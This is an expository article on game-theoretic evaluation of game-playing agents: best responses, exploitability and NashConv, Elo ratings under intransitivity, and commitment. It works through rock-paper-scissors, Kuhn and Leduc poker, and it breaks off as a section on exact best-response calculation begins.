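# Exploitability and best-response training: evaluating an agent against opponents fitted to its policy

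## Games, policies and best responses

Exploitability is the gap between what a perfect player could guarantee and what a game-playing agent earns against the opponent best suited to beat it. Best-response training improves an agent by repeatedly computing or training an opponent that beats the current agent and adding that opponent to the training material. Both ideas come from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. AI researchers have applied them mainly to poker, small benchmark games, the video game StarCraft II and the board game Go.

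### Policies and best responses in a one-move game

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses, so the two payoffs always add up to zero. Rock-paper-scissors is a convenient example. With +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, the player who chooses the row receives:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| **Paper** | +1 | 0 | −1 |
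| **Scissors** | −1 | +1 | 0 |

A policy, which game theorists call a strategy, gives the probability of each action in each situation the player can observe. A pure policy, such as "always play rock", involves no randomness. A mixed policy assigns probabilities to several pure policies, and its expected payoff is the average result over all the random choices.

Take a player who chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Paper wins against this player in half the games and loses in a quarter, for an average score of +1/4. Rock averages 0 and scissors −1/4. Paper is therefore the best response, the policy with the highest average score against the opponent's given policy. Mixing paper with another move would lower the average, because a mixture's score is the weighted average of the scores of its parts. Nash (1951) used this property in *Non-Cooperative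 Games* to show that checking the pure policies is enough, so a best responder never needs to randomise, even when its opponent does.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each action a third of the time. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and pure policies has at least one equilibrium if players may mix their pure policies. His proof defines a rule that takes any set of policies and shifts probability towards the pure policies that would earn more than the current mixture. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the rule leaves at least one set unchanged, which happens only when no player can gain by deviating alone.

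For two-player zero-sum games John von Neumann had proved something stronger in 1928. Suppose that one player must announce a policy and the other may then choose a best response to it. If only pure policies are available, announcing first in rock-paper-scissors means losing every game. Once players may mix (and announce the probabilities, though not the action that the dice will pick), the order stops mattering. This is the minimax theorem. Writing v₁(π₁, π₂) for player one's expected payoff when the players use policies π₁ and π₂:

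max over π₁ of min over π₂ of v₁(π₁, π₂) = min over π₂ of max over π₁ of v₁(π₁, π₂) = v*

The game value v* is the average payoff player one can guarantee with optimal play. Player two can play so that player one averages no more than v*. In rock-paper-scissors, v* is 0.

Some two-player zero-sum games have many equilibria. Nash pointed out that in these games, one player's policy from any equilibrium also forms an equilibrium with the other player's policy from any other, so a policy can be called optimal without specifying which equilibrium the opponent is playing. This can fail in other kinds of games. An equilibrium policy is optimal only in the sense that it limits losses, and it is not designed to exploit a weak opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, playing each move one-third of the time earns exactly 0 on average against a player who always chooses rock, while always playing paper would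 win every game.

### Many moves and hidden cards

A game tree describes a game that lasts longer than one move. The root is the start of the game, each branch is an action by a player or by chance, such as the deal of a card, and each leaf carries the final payoffs. A history is a path from the root. In the paper on *OpenSpiel*, a software library for research on games, Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues (2019) distinguish perfect-information games such as chess and Go, where the players see the whole history, from imperfect-information games such as poker, where they do not. In an imperfect-information game, a player acts from an information state, which is a set of histories that the player cannot tell apart. A policy gives one set of action probabilities for each information state.

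Rock-paper-scissors can be described in the same way. In Lanctot and colleagues' version, the first player writes a choice on a piece of paper and places it face down before the second player writes one. The second player cannot see that choice and so has a single information state containing three histories.

A three-card poker game, which Kuhn solved completely in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, shows how this works with more than one move. Researchers still use it as a test case. Each player puts in one chip and draws one card from a pack containing a Jack, a Queen and a King. Player one either bets another chip or passes. After a bet, player two either calls by matching it or folds and loses the first chip. After a pass, player two may also pass, or may bet, and then player one must call or fold. If nobody folds, the player with the higher card wins one chip, or two if there was a bet.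 There are six deals and five courses of betting, which make thirty plays. When player one holds the Queen, they cannot know whether player two holds the Jack or the King, so those two histories belong to one information state and the policy must treat them alike.

Kuhn counted 27 pure policies for player one and 64 for player two. Most of them contain plain mistakes, such as folding a King. Without the mistakes five choices remain open, each with its own probability:

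- a: player one opens with a bet when holding the Jack, which is a bluff
- b: player one, having passed with the Queen, calls a bet
- c: player one opens with a bet when holding the King
- p: player two bets with the Jack after a pass, also a bluff
- q: player two calls a bet when holding the Queen

Adding up the six deals gives player one's average winnings per hand:

[a(1 − 3q) + b(3p − 1) + c(q − p) − p] / 6

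If player two sets p and q to 1/3, all three brackets in this expression vanish, and player one loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand whatever a, b and c are. This is player two's only equilibrium policy. Player one has an equilibrium policy for every c from 0 to 1, with a = c/3 and b = (1 + c)/3. The game's value to player one is therefore −1/18, which Kuhn attributed to having to move first.

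An agent that plays both seats in turn needs a policy for each. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues note in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* that the value of such a pair of games is zero, since one seat's disadvantage is the other's advantage. This is useful in large games, where nobody knows the value of either seat.

Best responses are just as easy to find. Suppose player two calls correctly (q = 1/3) but never bluffs (p = 0). The bracket after b is now negative and the one after c is positive, so player one should never call with the Queen and should always bet the King. Player one then wins 1/18 of a chip per hand instead of losing 1/18. *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker* (Hoehn, Southey and colleagues, 2005) divides player two's possible values of p and q into six regions, each with its own pure best response for player one.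 The borders all cross at the equilibrium.

The threshold of 1/3 follows from comparing player one's payoffs for calling and folding with the Queen. Player two always bets a King after a pass and bets a Jack with probability p, so a bet is a bluff with probability p/(1 + p) when player one holds the Queen. Calling wins two chips against the Jack and loses two against the King, while folding loses one. Calling is therefore better than folding when more than a quarter of the bets are bluffs, which happens when p exceeds 1/3.

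### Freezing the other player

Nobody can write out such a formula for full-sized poker or Go. The usual workaround is to fix the other player's policy, which turns the game into a single-player problem. In the three-card game, if player one passes with the Queen, they will face a bet with probability (1 + p)/2. Once p is fixed, that probability is part of player one's environment, like the odds of drawing a particular card.

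Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, set out the general construction. Let P(s′ | s, x, y) be the probability that the game moves from state s to state s′ when the learner takes action x and the opponent takes action y, and let σ(y | s) be the probability that the frozen opponent takes y. Averaging over the opponent's actions gives new transition probabilities in which the opponent no longer appears:

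P_σ(s′ | s, x) = Σ over y of σ(y | s) · P(s′ | s, x, y)

The same averaging applies to the rewards. The result is a Markov decision process, the standard model of a single decision-maker in an uncertain environment. An optimal policy in this process is a best response to σ.

The construction is harder to apply when the frozen opponent is a mixture, which picks one of several complete policies at the start and keeps to it. The learner cannot see which policy it is facing. Bighashdel and colleagues therefore assume perfect recall, meaning that players forget nothing they have seen or done. Kuhn's theorem then makes the mixture equivalent to a single policy that randomises afresh at each decision, so the same construction applies.

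Reinforcement learning methods improve a program's policy by trial and error, making actions more likely when they lead to higher rewards. They need a numerical reward and many attempts, but no examples of good play. A frozen opponent leaves a single-agent problem, so in *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) could use standard reinforcement learning algorithms to search for best responses. The responder may use the opponent's policy but may not look at the opponent's cards, because a best response has to work from the same information states as any other policy. The search therefore guesses the hidden cards using the probabilities implied by the opponent's policy and visible actions.

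The reduction is exact against a frozen opponent but fails when both sides are learning, because the environment then changes as fast as the learner adapts to it. Garrido-Merchán (2026) makes this point in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* and stresses that people often invoke the reduction where it does not apply.

### Self-play, ratings and cycles

Self-play trains an agent against its own current version, which puts the learner in that position. It has still worked very well in some games. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) lists chess, shogi and Go among the games where self-play programs easily beat humans, and describes these games as mostly transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A usually beats C. In such games, beating its former self is a reasonable sign that an agent is improving.

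In rock-paper-scissors, beating its earlier versions does not show that an agent has improved. A self-play learner that starts with rock moves to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. Each version beats the one before it but loses every game to an opponent that always plays the move that beats it. Real learning algorithms adjust probabilities gradually and can represent mixed policies, but they can still fail in self-play. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that in naive self-play such algorithms generally cycle, diverge or behave chaotically, and can end up with policies that lose as much as the game allows against a best response. One way to address this is to train against a population of saved policies.

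Cycles also spoil the usual ways of comparing finished agents. The simplest comparison is the head-to-head score, the average result of matches between two given agents. To compare many agents at once, researchers often use Elo ratings, which come from chess. Each player gets one number, and the difference between two numbers predicts the result:

expected score of A against B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

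Here R_A and R_B are the two players' ratings. A player rated 400 points higher is expected to score about 10/11 of the available game points. After each game, the ratings change to bring the predicted score closer to the actual result, and they change more when the result is further from the prediction.

A rating system that gives each player one number can only rank players on a single scale. If three agents always play rock, paper and scissors respectively and meet equally often, they get equal ratings. The formula then predicts an even match for every pair, although one side wins every time. Adding a copy of one agent changes the ratings even though no agent has improved. With a second scissors agent, rock wins two matches out of three, scissors breaks even and paper wins one out of three, so rock ranks first. With a second paper agent instead, scissors ranks first.

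The effect is general. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) proves that when results do not fit a single scale, long-run ratings depend on how often each pair of players meets. In an example from *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), one agent wins most of its games against each of two others, yet Elo gives it the same rating as one of them.

How much this matters depends on how common cycles are outside toy games. The social-choice paper cites violations of transitivity among Go programs and in records of human chess. *JiangJun* (2023), a study of Chinese chess, found a cycle among the saved checkpoints of an agent trained in the style of AlphaZero, the self-play program for chess, shogi and Go. The frequency of cycles also seems to vary with skill. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) describes earlier work in which many real games resemble a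 spinning top, wide in the middle and narrow at the ends, because cycles are common among players of middling skill and rare among the best. This gives some reason to trust a ranking of strong agents more than a ranking of mediocre ones. But such counts cover only the players that somebody has collected, and a policy that nobody has trained yet may beat the top-ranked one.

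## Why a fitted opponent tests what a fixed opponent cannot

Matches against a chosen set of fixed opponents measure how well a policy does against that set, but not how much it would lose to an opponent built to beat it. A developer who selects policies by such matches may end up with one that loses heavily to a best responder, because a player never needs to randomise to do well against a fixed opponent but often does against a best responder.

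### Scores against fixed opponents

Write U(p, m) for the average score of policy p against opponent m. If p plays each pure policy i with probability p(i), then

U(p, m) = Σ over i of p(i) · U(i, m)

If m is fixed, the terms U(i, m) are constants and the score is linear in the probabilities. Moving ten percentage points of probability from one pure policy to another changes the score by the same amount whatever the starting mixture. By Nash's argument about best responses, some pure policy always scores at least as well as any mixture. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) states the equivalent fact that a Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that never randomises.

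Suppose the test opponent is the rock-paper-scissors player who chooses rock half the time. Always playing paper earns an average of 1/4 per game against this opponent, while the equilibrium policy, a uniform mix of the three moves, earns 0. A developer who keeps the higher-scoring policy therefore discards the equilibrium policy for one that loses every game to an opponent who always plays scissors.

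Adding opponents does not help if the developer averages the results. The average score against a panel equals the score against one mixed opponent that picks a panel member at random before each match. That score is linear too, so some pure policy again does at least as well as any mixture.

### Scores against a best responder

In a two-player zero-sum game, the best responder is the opponent that holds the tested policy to its lowest score:

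W(p) = min over m of U(p, m)

The opponent that achieves the minimum changes with p. In rock-paper-scissors this is enough to reverse the ranking:

| Tested policy | Score against the unbalanced player | Score against a best responder |
|---|---|---|
| Always paper | +1/4 | −1 |
| Always rock | 0 | −1 |
| Rock 1/2, paper 1/4, scissors 1/4 | 0 | −1/4 |
| Uniform mix | 0 | 0 |

The last three policies score the same against the fixed opponent, although one of them loses every game to its best response and another does not lose on average against any opponent.

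Mixing can raise W because a responder has to settle on one reply to the whole mixture. Suppose an agent plays policy p with probability λ and policy p′ otherwise. For every opponent m,

λ · U(p, m) + (1 − λ) · U(p′, m) ≥ λ · W(p) + (1 − λ) · W(p′)

since no opponent can push either policy below its own worst case. The best responder to the mixture is one of these opponents, so the mixture's worst case is at least the average of the two separate worst cases. A function with this property is concave. In rock-paper-scissors, always rock and always paper each score −1 against their best responders. A half-and-half mix of the two scores only −1/2, because the best reply, paper, beats rock but merely draws with paper.

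Kuhn's three-card poker game shows the same effect in a game with hidden cards. Suppose player one never opens with a bet and has only to choose b, the probability of calling a bet with the Queen. By Kuhn's formula, player one averages −b/6 chips per hand if player two never bluffs and (2b − 1)/6 if player two always bluffs. Both averages are linear in b, and a best responder picks whichever is lower, so player one does best at b = 1/3, where the two lines cross. Never calling loses 1/6 of a chip per hand, because player two then always bluffs. Always calling also loses 1/6, because player two then never bluffs. Calling a third of the time loses only 1/18.

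Concavity allows mixing to help but does not guarantee that it will. In perfect-information games such as chess and Go, some pure policy is always optimal. A fitted opponent is still useful in these games because it searches for replies that beat the policy under test.

### What a panel of opponents can establish

The developer could instead record the lowest score over a panel. This is better than the average, but it is still only an upper bound on W(p), because a best responder does at least as much damage as the worst opponent on the panel, and possibly far more. Suppose the panel consists of a player who always chooses rock, one who always chooses paper and the unbalanced player. Always playing paper scores +1, 0 and +1/4 against them. Nobody on the panel beats it, and the developer could not tell from these results that its worst case is −1. Adding an opponent who plays scissors would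 fix this panel, but in a large game nobody knows in advance which opponent is missing.

A stronger fixed opponent can also fail to expose a bad policy. In rock-paper-scissors, the uniform mix is unbeatable, but every policy has an expected score of exactly 0 against it, so those scores can't be used to tell good policies from bad ones. Likewise, player one's expected score against player two's equilibrium policy in Kuhn's game is the same for any choice of a, b and c. A policy scores worse against an equilibrium opponent if it makes outright blunders, such as folding a King, but not if it only chooses its frequencies badly.

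Timbers and colleagues compared fixed and fitted opponents in Leduc poker, a benchmark game with six cards and two rounds of betting. They trained an agent with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and matched it against a near-equilibrium policy computed with CFR+. The A2C agent lost 0.72 chips per game. A best responder would have won 4.78 chips from it over a pair of games, one in each seat, or about 2.4 per game. Against a player choosing actions at random, a best responder would have won 4.74 over the same pair. The match against CFR+ showed that the trained agent was the weaker player, but not that a well-chosen opponent could win about as much from it as from a random player.

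Full-sized poker has also produced reversals. In 2011, Johanson and colleagues computed how much entrants to the previous year's Annual Computer Poker Competition would lose to a best responder. They measured losses per game in thousandths of a big blind, the larger of the game's two forced bets. A player who folds every hand loses 750. The top-ranked program, Rockhopper, would lose 300, while Hyperborean.IRO would lose only 135, although it had lost to Rockhopper by about 3 per game. PULPO, which would lose 399, won the event that rewarded total winnings against the other entrants. Its designers had accepted larger losses to a best responder in return for larger profits from weak opponents.

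These cases show that the two kinds of test can disagree, but not how often. Rudolph and colleagues compared seven learning methods on five games and found that the methods a best responder could exploit least also tended to win the direct matches. A developer who has only match results may therefore have a reasonable ranking, but cannot tell whether it is one of the exceptions.

### Reacting to moves and depending on the policy

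A fixed opponent can react to the other player's moves, as long as its rule for reacting is the same whoever it meets. Consider a rock-paper-scissors program that always plays the move that would have beaten its opponent's previous move. A player who opens with rock can expect paper next and should play scissors. The program then plays rock, which loses to paper, and next scissors, which loses to rock. Repeating rock, scissors, paper wins every game after the first. The program is a fixed opponent over the whole match, so the linear argument applies and a pure plan is enough to beat it.

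That winning plan is completely predictable, so an opponent fitted to it would win every game, including the first. If the tested policy were replaced with another that happened to make the same moves in a particular match, the reactive program would reply exactly as before, provided its random draws were the same. An opponent fitted to the new policy might play differently from the start, because it responds to what that policy would have done in situations that never arose, as well as to the moves it made.

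Trained policies can also react to an opponent during a game. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) compared population-based training methods with neural fictitious self-play on Leduc poker. Neural fictitious self-play reached lower exploitability, but the population-based policies won more from a set of fixed programs. The paper's tentative explanation was that these policies could recognise an opponent's flaws and adjust to them during play. Even if a policy does this, the policy itself stays fixed after training.

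An opponent that reacts to moves takes the history of the game as input, while an opponent that depends on the agent's policy takes the policy itself. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024), a paper on decision theory, represents the second kind of dependence with a dependence function F, which maps the agent's policy p to the policies of other parts of its environment. The opponent's policy is then m = F(p). A fixed opponent corresponds to a constant F, and a best responder to an F that always returns the reply most damaging to the agent.

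Bell and colleagues extend the Markov decision process to what they call a Newcomblike decision process, in which the next state and the reward depend on the agent's action probabilities as well as on the action taken. One of their examples is an old puzzle called Death in Damascus. A traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and survives, for a reward of 10, only if Death goes to the other city. Death knows the traveller's policy and goes to each city with the probability that the policy gives it. A traveller who stays with probability x therefore earns 20x(1 − x) on average, which is 0 for either pure policy and 5 for an even mix. Mixing does better because the environment depends on the policy, even though Death is not playing a best response.

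This dependence can also prevent ordinary training from settling on a policy. Many reinforcement learning programs estimate a value for each action and favour the action with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, such a learner can settle on a policy only if every action the policy chooses has the highest value given that policy. In Damascus, only the even mix meets this condition. A learner that nearly always takes the action it rates highest never mixes evenly, so it never settles.

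### Seeing the probabilities but not the draw

A best responder has access to the policy's probability of playing rock but not to its next move. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) makes the same distinction for games in which one player commits to a policy and the other sees the commitment before replying. Committing to a mixture differs from drawing a pure policy at random and then committing to it, because in the second case the other player sees the result of the draw.

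The difference appears in the order of two operations. A responder who sees only the probabilities chooses one reply, and the random draw comes afterwards. A responder who saw the draw could choose a separate reply to each outcome, and the tested policy would then score

Σ over i of p(i) · W(i)

If the opponent saw each draw before responding, the agent's score would be linear in the probabilities, so mixing would not help, and every policy in rock-paper-scissors would score −1. For software, it is usually reasonable to assume that the draws stay hidden. Bell and colleagues point out that a program can at least behave pseudo-randomly even when its source code reveals the probabilities. But this protection disappears if the opponent also learns the seed for the program's random choices.

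### An unknown opponent instead of a fitted one

A sceptic could accept this arithmetic and still deny that the opponent has to depend on the policy. W(p) is a minimum over opponents, so one can read it as the score against a fixed but unknown opponent, with the developer assuming the worst. On this reading, fitting an opponent to the policy is only a way of computing the worst-case score.

In two-player zero-sum games, a policy's worst-case score does not depend on whether the opponent studied the policy or happened to play the best reply to it. Conitzer introduces this score through a very pessimistic player, who assumes that the opponent will always pick the reply that is worst for that player. The policies that are best for this pessimist are also the best ones to commit to when the opponent can observe the commitment, and they are the equilibrium policies.

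A fixed opponent is still not enough, because the worst opponent depends on the policy. For always rock it is paper, and for always paper it is scissors. The cautious developer therefore has to search again for each policy, which is what fitting an opponent means. The sceptic's reading also requires the set to contain every possible opponent, while a real panel contains only those that somebody has already built.

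### Opponents with payoffs of their own

Outside zero-sum games the two readings give different numbers. In the following game, each cell lists the row player's payoff and then the column player's:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Down** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

This is Conitzer's example with one point added to the row player's payoff in every cell. Up earns one point more than Down against both Left and Right, so it scores higher against every fixed opponent and every panel of them. Up also has the better worst case, since the row player does worst against Left, where Up earns 2 and Down earns 1.

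A best responder in this game maximises its own payoff, which no longer means lowering the row player's. If the column player knows the row player will play Up, it prefers Left and the row player gets 2. If it knows the row player will play Down, it prefers Right and the row player gets 3. Down therefore gives the row player more than Up when the opponent responds to the policy, even though it gives less against every fixed opponent.

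The row player can do better still by mixing. If the row player chooses Up with probability x, the column player earns x from Left and 1 − x from Right. The column player therefore chooses Right when x is below 1/2, and the row player averages 3 + x, which is 3.49 at x = 0.49. At exactly 1/2 the column player is indifferent, and the row player gets 3.5 if the tie goes in their favour but only 1.5 if it does not. Game theorists call the optimum when ties favour the player who commits a *strong Stackelberg equilibrium*, as *Pure or Unstable* (2026) explains. Researchers have also studied the lowest payoff that this player might receive.

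When x exceeds 1/2, the column player switches to Left and the row player's average drops to 1 + x. This sudden drop makes the score non-concave, so the earlier concavity argument does not extend to games where the responder has its own objective.

Conitzer and Sandholm (2006) studied how to compute the best commitment in such games, and *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) extended their work. For each of the column player's pure replies, the method finds the row player's best mixture among those that make that reply optimal. It then keeps the mixture with the highest payoff. For Left, x must be at least 1/2 and the best payoff is 2, at x = 1. For Right, x must be at most 1/2 and the best payoff is 3.5, at x = 1/2. Finding each mixture is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve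 efficiently, so the method remains practical in games with many rows and columns.

The only Nash equilibrium of the game is Up and Left, which pays the row player 2. The row player can earn at least this much by committing to the best mixture, provided ties go their way. Leonardos and Melolidakis (2016) proved in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* that, except in games with certain coincidental ties, whenever a pure policy is the best commitment, it forms a Nash equilibrium with the other player's best reply. The best commitment can therefore earn more than every equilibrium only if it is a mixture, as it is here.

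Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory, has a similar structure. In the version that Bell and colleagues use, a predictor who knows the agent's policy fills an opaque box with a probability equal to the agent's chance of taking only that box. For any given policy, taking both boxes earns 5 more on average than taking one. Yet an agent that always takes one box earns 10 on average, while an agent that always takes both earns 5. Comparing actions with everything else held fixed gives the wrong answer because changing the policy also changes the chance that the box is full. The predictor has no payoffs of its own, so this dependence does not require a rational opponent.

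### How opponents come to know a policy

Few opponents can read a policy directly. The best responder that Johanson and colleagues computed had access to every probability in strategies that can take up many gigabytes. Johanson and colleagues thought it unlikely that an adversary without the complete strategy could win the full 135 per game from even the least exploitable program. In *Using Response Functions to Measure Strategy Strength*, Davis, Burch and Bowling (2014) object more generally that exploitability measures the worst case but not how likely it is. They also cite evidence that a less exploitable policy can do worse in direct play against a variety of opponents.

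The objection limits what W(p) can predict, but it does not justify going back to fixed opponents, because real opponents can learn about a policy without reading it, most simply by playing against it repeatedly. After 100 games, the unbalanced rock-paper-scissors player will have played rock about 50 times, give or take 5, while a uniform player would have played it about 33 times. An opponent who keeps count can start playing paper more often long before the estimate is exact. In a larger game, learning takes longer because there are more situations to observe, and the opponent may end up only partly fitted to the policy. Davis (2015) looked for static policies that hold up against opponents who learn by sampling them.

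Opponents can also learn from one copy of a program and use the knowledge against another. Bell and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars. Human drivers can learn how a model of car behaves by reading about it or by meeting several cars of that model. Drivers who know that these cars rarely take risks may cut in front of them more often, and Bell and colleagues cite reports of drivers bullying cautious cars in this way.

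An experiment on a single car could miss this effect. Suppose a random draw each morning sets the car to drive carefully or aggressively, and other drivers cannot tell which. They treat it the same either way, so the comparison holds their behaviour fixed. Careful driving may look clearly better in the experiment and then lose part of its advantage when the company installs it in every car.

Anyone with a copy of the program has query access, meaning they can run it as often as computing power allows, and this gives an opponent far more data. The exploiters that beat superhuman Go programs learned from games against frozen versions of their targets. The opponent does not need to understand the code. Bell and colleagues note that running the program repeatedly will estimate its probabilities even when the exact values are hard to extract from the source code. Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues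 go further in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, where they study environments that simulate the agent and respond to what it would do in hypothetical situations.

A developer can make a policy's weaknesses harder to find by keeping the program private, limiting how often outsiders may play it, or changing the policy before opponents have learned much. These measures reduce the danger but don't remove the weaknesses. If a copy leaks, the policy's worst-case score stays the same, but opponents have a much better chance of holding it to that score.

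An agent sometimes loses nothing by planning for an observer, as in the two-player zero-sum games covered by the minimax theorem. Conitzer describes a similar result for security games, in which a defender assigns guards or patrols to several targets and an attacker picks one to attack. If guards who can cover a set of targets can also cover any subset of it, every optimal commitment for the defender is also an equilibrium policy when the attacker has not observed the defender. The defender can therefore use the same schedule without knowing whether the attacker has been watching.

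## Exploitability and NashConv defined and computed

### Gains from deviating

Let π be a full set of policies, one per player, and uᵢ(π) player i's expected payoff when everyone follows it. Player i's gain from deviating is the improvement a best response would bring if nobody else changed policy:

δᵢ(π) = max over πᵢ′ of uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(π)

Here π₋ᵢ stands for the other players' policies. The gain is never negative, because keeping the current policy is one of the options. NashConv adds up the gains:

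NashConv(π) = Σ over i of δᵢ(π)

NashConv is a sum of non-negative terms, so it is zero only when every term is zero, which happens exactly at a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, exploitability is half of NashConv.

Suppose both players in rock-paper-scissors choose rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Both have an expected payoff of 0, and either could gain 1/4 by switching to paper, so NashConv is 1/2 and exploitability is 1/4. If one player instead chooses all three moves equally often, only that player can gain by switching to paper. NashConv then falls to 1/4 and exploitability to 1/8.

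A player's gain from switching to a best response does not measure the faults in that player's own policy. In Kuhn's three-card poker, if player one plays an equilibrium policy and player two calls correctly but never bluffs, player one loses 1/18 of a chip per hand. Player one could win 1/18 by switching to a best response, a gain of 1/9. Player two cannot gain by switching, so NashConv is 1/9 and comes entirely from player one's gain, even though only player two's policy is faulty.

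### Why the game value cancels

Each seat's policy also has an exploitability of its own, measured from the game value v*. For player one this is the shortfall of the policy's worst-case score below v*. For player two it is the amount by which player one could exceed v*:

ε₁(π₁) = v* − min over π₂′ of u₁(π₁, π₂′)

ε₂(π₂) = max over π₁′ of u₁(π₁′, π₂) − v*

When the two are added, v* cancels:

ε₁(π₁) + ε₂(π₂) = max over π₁′ of u₁(π₁′, π₂) − min over π₂′ of u₁(π₁, π₂′)

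The right-hand side is NashConv, because the players' current payoffs add up to zero and drop out of the sum of the gains. A best responder that plays each seat half the time wins half of NashConv per game on average. Anyone testing a poker program therefore needs two best responses, but not the value of the game.

The same two calculations also bound the game's value, v*. Neither ε₁ nor ε₂ can be negative, so v* lies between the minimum and the maximum in the last formula, and NashConv is the width of that interval. When a pair of policies has low exploitability, the interval is therefore narrow and gives the value almost exactly.

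### Differences between papers

Authors differ on whether to divide NashConv by the number of players. Lanctot and colleagues divide it in the OpenSpiel paper, and Johanson and colleagues also average over the two seats, but other papers report NashConv itself. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel*, Walton and Lisy (2021) tried to reproduce published results for many of the library's algorithms. Some of the original papers reported exploitability and others NashConv, and some poker results were in thousandths of a big blind per hand, so Walton and Lisy converted everything to exploitability.

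Timbers and colleagues report a NashConv of 4.74 chips for a random player in Leduc poker. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.37 for the same random player because it divides NashConv by two. Someone who compared results from the two papers directly could mistake this difference in scale for a large improvement.

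Some games award one point for a win and none for a loss, so the payoffs add up to 1 instead of 0. If the payoffs add up to k, and b₁ and b₂ are the two best responses, the formula becomes:

exploitability = (u₁(b₁, π₂) + u₂(π₁, b₂) − k) / 2

Without the correction, an equilibrium in a one-point game would appear to have an exploitability of 1/2.

### Epsilon-equilibrium, regret and Elo

An ε-equilibrium is a set of policies from which no player can gain more than ε by deviating alone. The smallest ε that satisfies this is the largest gain available to any one player, whereas NashConv is the sum of all players' gains. If two players could gain 0.2 each, NashConv is 0.4 and the smallest ε is 0.2. If one could gain 0.4 and the other nothing, both are 0.4.

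Regret describes a sequence of games instead of a single set of policies. A player's average regret is how much more per round the best single policy would have earned against the opponent's actual policies than the player did. Suppose two learners both play rock, then paper, then scissors, and repeat. They draw every game, and no single move would have earned more than 0 over a full cycle, so neither has any regret. Yet in every round either player could have gained 1 by switching, so the NashConv of their current policies is always 2, the highest possible in this game.

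In a two-player zero-sum game, the sum of the players' average regrets equals the NashConv of their average policies, because the payoffs they actually earned cancel. A player follows an average policy by picking one of the past rounds at random and using that round's policy for the whole game. In the example, the average policy is the uniform mix, which has a NashConv of 0. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a widely used algorithm for solving poker games, relies on this relationship. It reduces regret separately at each information state, and its average policy approaches an equilibrium even if its latest policy does not.

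Unlike an Elo rating, exploitability does not depend on which opponents a player has faced. But it is measured in the game's payoff units, so values are difficult to compare between games. Li and colleagues report an exploitability for a random player of 0.46 in Kuhn poker and 2.37 in Leduc poker, where players can bet more chips.

### More players and shared interests

NashConv has the same definition in games with three or more players and in games where the players' interests partly coincide. It is no harder to compute for a given set of policies, since each player's gain still requires one best response to the others' frozen policies. A NashConv of zero still means the policies are in equilibrium, but NashConv no longer limits how much a player can lose.

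Suppose three players each choose heads or tails. If one chooses differently from the other two, that player pays each of them one chip. Everyone choosing heads is an equilibrium, because anyone who switched alone would lose two chips. But if two players switch to tails together, the third loses two chips without changing anything. NashConv measures only what each player could gain by deviating alone, so it is zero here despite this danger.

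With partly shared interests, the players may also choose policies from different equilibria. Marris, Muller and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers*, use the example of two drivers at a junction who can go or wait. Suppose going alone earns 1, waiting earns 0 and a crash costs each driver 10. There are three equilibria: either driver goes while the other waits, or each goes with probability 1/11. All three have a NashConv of zero, but the drivers' expected combined payoff is 1 in the first two and 0 in the mixed one, where both usually wait and occasionally crash. If each driver follows the equilibrium that favours them, both go and they crash. In a two-player zero-sum game, choosing policies from different equilibria does no harm.

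For this reason Marris and colleagues recommend reporting the players' payoffs alongside any measure of distance from equilibrium. They also use measures based on correlated equilibrium, in which a trusted device draws a combination of actions from an agreed distribution and privately tells each player which action to take. In a correlated equilibrium, no player can gain by replacing a recommended action with another. A coarse correlated equilibrium only requires that no player can gain by deciding, before hearing the recommendation, to ignore it. If σ is the distribution, a is the drawn combination of actions and aᵢ is player i's part of it, the corresponding gaps are:

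CE gap = Σ over i and aᵢ of σ(aᵢ) · max(0, max over b of E[uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a) | aᵢ])

CCE gap = Σ over i of max(0, max over b of E[uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a)])

A traffic light that picks one of two drivers with equal probability to go, and has the other wait, has a gap of zero on both measures. Neither driver gains by disobeying, since a driver told to go knows the other is waiting and a driver told to wait would crash by going. Each driver averages 1/2 by obeying. Ignoring the light would earn −4.5 by always going and 0 by always waiting, so the better deviation still loses 1/2 relative to obeying, which the CCE formula counts as zero. If the players' choices are independent, as in a Nash equilibrium, both gaps equal NashConv.

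### The exact calculation

The exact method finds a best response by walking through the game tree. Its main difficulty is that the responder has to choose one action for each information state, not one for each history.

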